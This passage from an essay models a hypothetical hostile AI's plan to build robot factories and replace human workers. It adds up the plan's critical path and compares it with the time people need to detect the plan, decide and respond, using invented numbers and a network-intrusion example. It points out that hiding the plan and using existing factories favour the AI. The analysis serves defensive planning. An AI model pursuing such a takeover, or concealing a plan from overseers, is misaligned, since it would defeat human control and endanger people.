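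Some of these views are compatible. AI research could speed up enormously in 2027 while most companies take until the 2040s to reorganise their work. People's safety in the meantime would depend on what a hostile system could do and how quickly humans could stop it.

### Adding up a plan and a response

One way to judge that is to list the steps a plan can't do without, add up the waits on its critical path, and compare the total with the time people need to respond. Suppose an AI system wants enough robots to do without human workers, and its plan has these steps:

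| Step | Months | Can start after |
|---|---|---|
| Design the factory | 1 | – |
| Order the machine tools | 8 | the design |
| Construct the building | 9 | the design |
| Install and adjust the tools | 3 | tools and building |
| Make enough robots | 24 | installation |

The tools arrive while the building is still going up, so their eight months don't add to the total. The critical path is 1 + 9 + 3 + 24, or 37 months, and a system that could design the factory instantly would shorten it by one month.

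If A is the length of this path, people can stop the plan only if

detection + decision + response < A

Detection here means the time from the start of the plan until someone recognises it as a threat. The safety ratio is A divided by the sum on the left, and people are in time if it is above 1. The numbers below are invented, and the last two rows describe an intruder trying to spread through a company's computers:

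| Case | Plan | Detect | Decide | Respond | Safety ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot factory, noticed after a year | 37 months | 12 | 9 | 6 | 1.4 |
| Same, but existing factories make the robots in half the time | 25 months | 12 | 9 | 6 | 0.9 |
| Original plan, hidden for 30 months | 37 months | 30 | 9 | 6 | 0.8 |
| Hidden for 30 months, but officials already have the powers they need | 37 months | 30 | 1 | 1 | 1.2 |
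| Computer intrusion on a working day | 72 hours | 24 | 2 | 10 | 2.0 |
| Computer intrusion over a holiday | 72 hours | 70 | 2 | 10 | 0.9 |

Slow surroundings protect people only when they slow the attacker more than they slow the defenders. Neither the length of the plan nor the speed of the response is a good measure of the danger on its own. In the table, a three-day attack fails (fifth row) while a three-year plan succeeds (third row). If every delay in the table were ten times as long, all six outcomes would stay the same.

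The second row shows what a system could gain by using existing industry, since saving 12 months of production is worth far more to it than designing the factory instantly. The third shows the value of secrecy. In both cases, an extra year's wait for a building permit would help defenders if the system applied for the permit and similar procedures didn't delay the officials who had to respond.

Suppose people are equally likely to notice a hidden plan at any point in its 37 months. If deciding and responding take 15 months, they have to notice it within the first 22, which gives them a 59% chance of being in time. If they prepare beforehand and need only two months, the chance rises to 95%. With a 15-month response, the plan would have to take about 25 years to give them the same chance.
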